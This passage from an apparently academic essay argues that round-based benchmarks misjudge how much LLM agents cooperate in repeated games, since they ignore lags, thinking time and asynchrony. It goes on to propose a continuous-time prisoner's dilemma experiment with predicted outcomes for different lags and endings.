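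Tewolde and colleagues also ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma with continuation chances of 70 and 90 per cent and found little difference. Grim trigger needs a chance of only 50 per cent to sustain cooperation, so theory allows cooperation in all three cases, and the result doesn't show that models ignore the future. But under reputation, models tended to cooperate more when the chance of another round was lower, the opposite of what theory predicts. The table gives the directions that equilibrium reasoning implies, and models may not follow them.

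Making agents choose simultaneously can make cooperation look easier or harder than it would be if they moved at different times. When agents move at different times, patient agents with common interests find it easier to leave a bad convention, but two agents using tit-for-tat can get stuck in permanent defection after a single mistake.

Round-based tests also ignore differences in speed between agents. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a central coordinator collects all the actions before it calculates the results. In real time, the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma depends on the longer of the two agents' lags, so a test that treats their speeds as equal will overestimate cooperation in a pair with one slow member. When games were repeated in *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it. In real time, the version without reasoning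 would probably have replied sooner without scoring lower.

For sellers, the error is in the opposite direction, because a fast seller can use its speed to keep a slower rival's prices high. A test that collects all bids before the buyer reads any also removes the advantage of being first. In *Magentic Marketplace*, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first proposal in some conditions.

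When thinking takes no time, an agent can deliberate before every move without weakening its threat to retaliate. Ignoring thinking time can also hide missed deadlines, as *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) found using timed office and household tasks, such as ordering a cab if nobody answers a message within three minutes. GPT-5 with high reasoning completed 34.4 per cent of these tasks when the clock ignored its thinking time and none when the clock counted it. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 26.7 to 8.1 per cent. Nobody in these tasks gains by defecting, so the results show only that agents respond too late, not whether this hurts cooperation. Thinking time can help cooperation, as it did when it deterred Mor and Rosenschein's agents from defecting at the last moment.

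*CoopEval* gives its agents exact reports of recent actions, but these don't reveal a partner's strategy. An agent submits a probability for each action and the software draws one, so a partner that cooperates nine times out of ten will sometimes seem hostile. Real services add false alarms and delayed reports, which should reduce cooperation further. More information doesn't always help, since the models cooperated less when their reputation records also covered partners' earlier partners.

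In most repeated tests, an agent that takes too much in one round can take less in the next. The test with a shared energy reserve is more realistic because damage to the reserve persists, but agents still act in rounds, so none can take the last of the stock just before another does. When agents can do this, as in a preemption game, a test with reversible choices will overstate cooperation.

The type of ending has no predictable effect on cooperation. A known end reduced cooperation in Dal Bó's four-round games, but the short games in Bologna showed the reverse. The ending described in the prompt matters as much as the actual schedule. Tewolde and colleagues always ran 15 rounds, told agents that each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and gave later rounds less weight in the score. This avoids the noise from games of random length without giving agents a last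 round to exploit. When the ending is hidden, as in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, researchers can't tell what the agents expected. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives models either a chance of continuing or a fixed number of rounds, which is the better comparison for studying how endings affect cooperation.

These errors should affect some mechanisms in *CoopEval* more than others. Repetition relies on a partner noticing a defection and responding in time. A contract can penalize a defector even if the partner never reacts, so the high score for contracts is more likely to hold for slow agents. But contracts require a reliable record of who did what, and enough time to agree on terms before anyone acts. Mediation also needs time beforehand, because the mediator must know who has delegated to it before it chooses.

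### The case for keeping rounds

Rounds let researchers change one thing at a time. If a model cooperates more when the chance of another round rises, network traffic can't be the reason. This control is easily lost in real-time tests. Froger and colleagues had to pause their simulated clock while models generated text, then move it forward by the time the generation should have taken. This kept server outages from being counted as slow thinking.

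Rounds also make it easier to compare models. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured time in generated tokens, which makes results repeatable on any hardware. They warn that comparing models this way may be unfair, because models divide text into tokens differently.

Many agents take turns. Two agents that bargain by message, or that edit a file only while holding a lock on it, are playing something close to a round-based game. Short enough rounds can also approximate continuous play, as they did in the 60-step games in Santa Cruz.

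Round-based tests can include most of the features that current ones lack. Researchers can delay reports by ten rounds, let one agent move every round and the other every fortieth, add errors to the reports, or make some actions permanent. So the criticism of current tests applies mainly to long, equal rounds with perfect information.

Thinking time is harder to build into a test, because the agent decides how long to think. A researcher who fixes a model's lag in advance is assuming how fast it will react instead of measuring it. That assumption can change which model looks best. In the team level of their shooting game, Wang and colleagues compared play when the game waited for every agent with play when it advanced at fixed intervals.

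| Controller | Game waits | Every 250 ms | Every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Simple rule-based bot | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The two models that led when the game waited for their moves came last at both real-time settings, and the bot beat all four models. Part of the difference comes from hosting, since Gemma and Qwen ran on local hardware while the researchers reached the other two over the internet. A company choosing an agent for a fast-moving service would face the same difference.

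Agents also take turns less often as developers let them work in parallel. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested main agents that keep working while subagents carry out parts of the task. All nine agents completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one during the work than when they arrived in batches. Again, no agent had a reason to defect, but an agent that mishandles late results from its own subagents may also mishandle late news about a rival.

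Round-based tests are well suited to measuring whether a model understands an incentive, such as the difference between a 10 per cent and a 75 per cent chance that the game will end. They also predict live behaviour reasonably well when a protocol enforces turns, or when rounds are short compared with the whole interaction and the agents are about equally fast. They can't predict how much two agents will cooperate when one must decide whether to think for another half-minute while the other is already acting.

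### A test with a running clock

A suitable experiment would keep the payoff matrix fixed and vary the timing. Suppose two agents receive payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 per second, in games that either last exactly 600 seconds or end at a random time, after 600 seconds on average. Both agents start by cooperating, and each action stays in force until the agent changes it. An agent gets a turn when it receives news of its partner's action or when a timer it has set runs out, much like Alós-Ferrer and Kern's players. This requires few model calls when agents keep cooperating, because they need few turns.

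Every prompt would state both agents' lags and the type of ending. Every turn would show the time elapsed and, if the end time is known, the time remaining. Otherwise, differences in how well agents track time could hide the effect of the deadline, as Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations suggest.

The average lag would be 6, 60 or 240 seconds. For each average, one version would give both agents the same lag and another would make A fast and B slow.

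Three accounts make different predictions. Exact equilibrium theory rules out cooperation whenever the end is known. Friedman and Oprea's approximate theory predicts that the median pair will cooperate for a fraction 1 − 3.54τ of the game with these payoffs, where τ is the lag as a share of the game. With unequal lags, the same reasoning places A's earliest cutoff before B's average cutoff by

((T − P)τ_B + (P − S)τ_A)/(R − P),

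and B's is the same with the lags exchanged. Solving the two conditions together, with cutoffs spread evenly up to the end, gives almost the same total as equal lags, but A will usually defect first.

When the end is random, both theories allow cooperation if the longer lag is at most 600 × ln 2, or 416 seconds. The third account, from *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, is that moderate delays set off long chains of retaliation and very long delays leave time for only a few. The paper's experiment used equal lags, so the entries for unequal lags extend its reasoning.

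| Lags of A and B | Known end, exact theory | Known end, approximate theory | Random end, both theories | Retaliation chains, either ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s, 6 s | 0% | 96% | Cooperation possible | Most cooperation |
| 1 s, 11 s | 0% | 97% | Cooperation possible | Most cooperation |
| 60 s, 60 s | 0% | 65% | Cooperation possible | Least cooperation |
| 10 s, 110 s | 0% | 65% | Cooperation possible | A often exploits B |
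| 240 s, 240 s | 0% | 0% | Cooperation possible | Partial recovery |
| 20 s, 460 s | 0% | 0% | A defects | A exploits B for long periods |

These predictions are for agents that can switch freely between cooperation and defection. In a second version, an agent that defected could not switch back, but its partner could still respond. Both equilibrium theories predict the same results in every row, because they already assume that defection lasts once it begins. The retaliation account predicts that the recovery at 240 seconds would disappear and mutual defection would rise, because agents could no longer return to cooperation.

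In a third version, the first defection would fix both agents' actions until the end, leaving the partner with S. If both defected at the same moment, each would get P. Because neither agent can reply to a defection, the game becomes a single-round dilemma, and both equilibrium theories predict immediate defection for every lag and either ending. The retaliation account also predicts little cooperation, since a defector can't be punished. A model that is simply agreeable would cooperate about as much here as in the other versions. The newer models in *CoopEval* seem unlikely to do so, given how they behaved in single rounds.

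Each cell would run with two clocks. One would pause while a model thinks, so the lag is exactly what the experimenters set. The other would keep running, so the lag also includes thinking time. Wen and colleagues' method offers a repeatable way to run the second clock. On the service they used, generation time rose almost exactly in line with the number of tokens, at about 0.047 seconds per token, so 30 seconds of thinking corresponds to about 630 tokens. The experimenters should set the clock using each model's own measured rate. They should also let models finish reasoning, because Wen and colleagues found that cutting it short mostly left agents with no usable action.

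If an agent thinks for 30 seconds before each reply, a set lag of 6 seconds becomes 36, and the approximate theory's prediction for a known end falls from 96 to 79 per cent. A set lag of 60 seconds becomes 90, and the prediction falls from 65 to 47 per cent. At a set lag of 240 seconds, the prediction is zero with either clock. With a random end, 30 extra seconds would not move any row across the 416-second limit. Exact theory still predicts no cooperation before a known end. In both theories and the retaliation account, only the total lag matters, so results from the two clocks should lie on a single curve when plotted against it. If agents cooperate less on the running clock than their total lag explains, time pressure must also be changing their decisions.

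A comparison with ordinary rounds would test how well a grid of discrete time steps approximates continuous time. If the approximation works, agents that all have a 6-second lag should behave like agents playing 100 simultaneous rounds, and agents that all have a 60-second lag should behave like agents playing 10.

The full design combines six pairs of lags, two endings, three kinds of reversibility and two clocks, which makes 72 cells. If the share of time spent cooperating varies between games with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, each cell needs 72 games before a difference of 10 points reaches two standard errors, or 5,184 games per model in total. Researchers could start with the few cells that separate the accounts most clearly. With free switching and a known end, equal lags of 6 seconds separate exact from approximate theory, and a rise in cooperation between 60 and 240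 seconds would favour the retaliation account over both theories. With a random end, comparing equal lags of 240 seconds with lags of 20 and 460 seconds would show whether a difference in speed destroys cooperation when the average lag stays the same.
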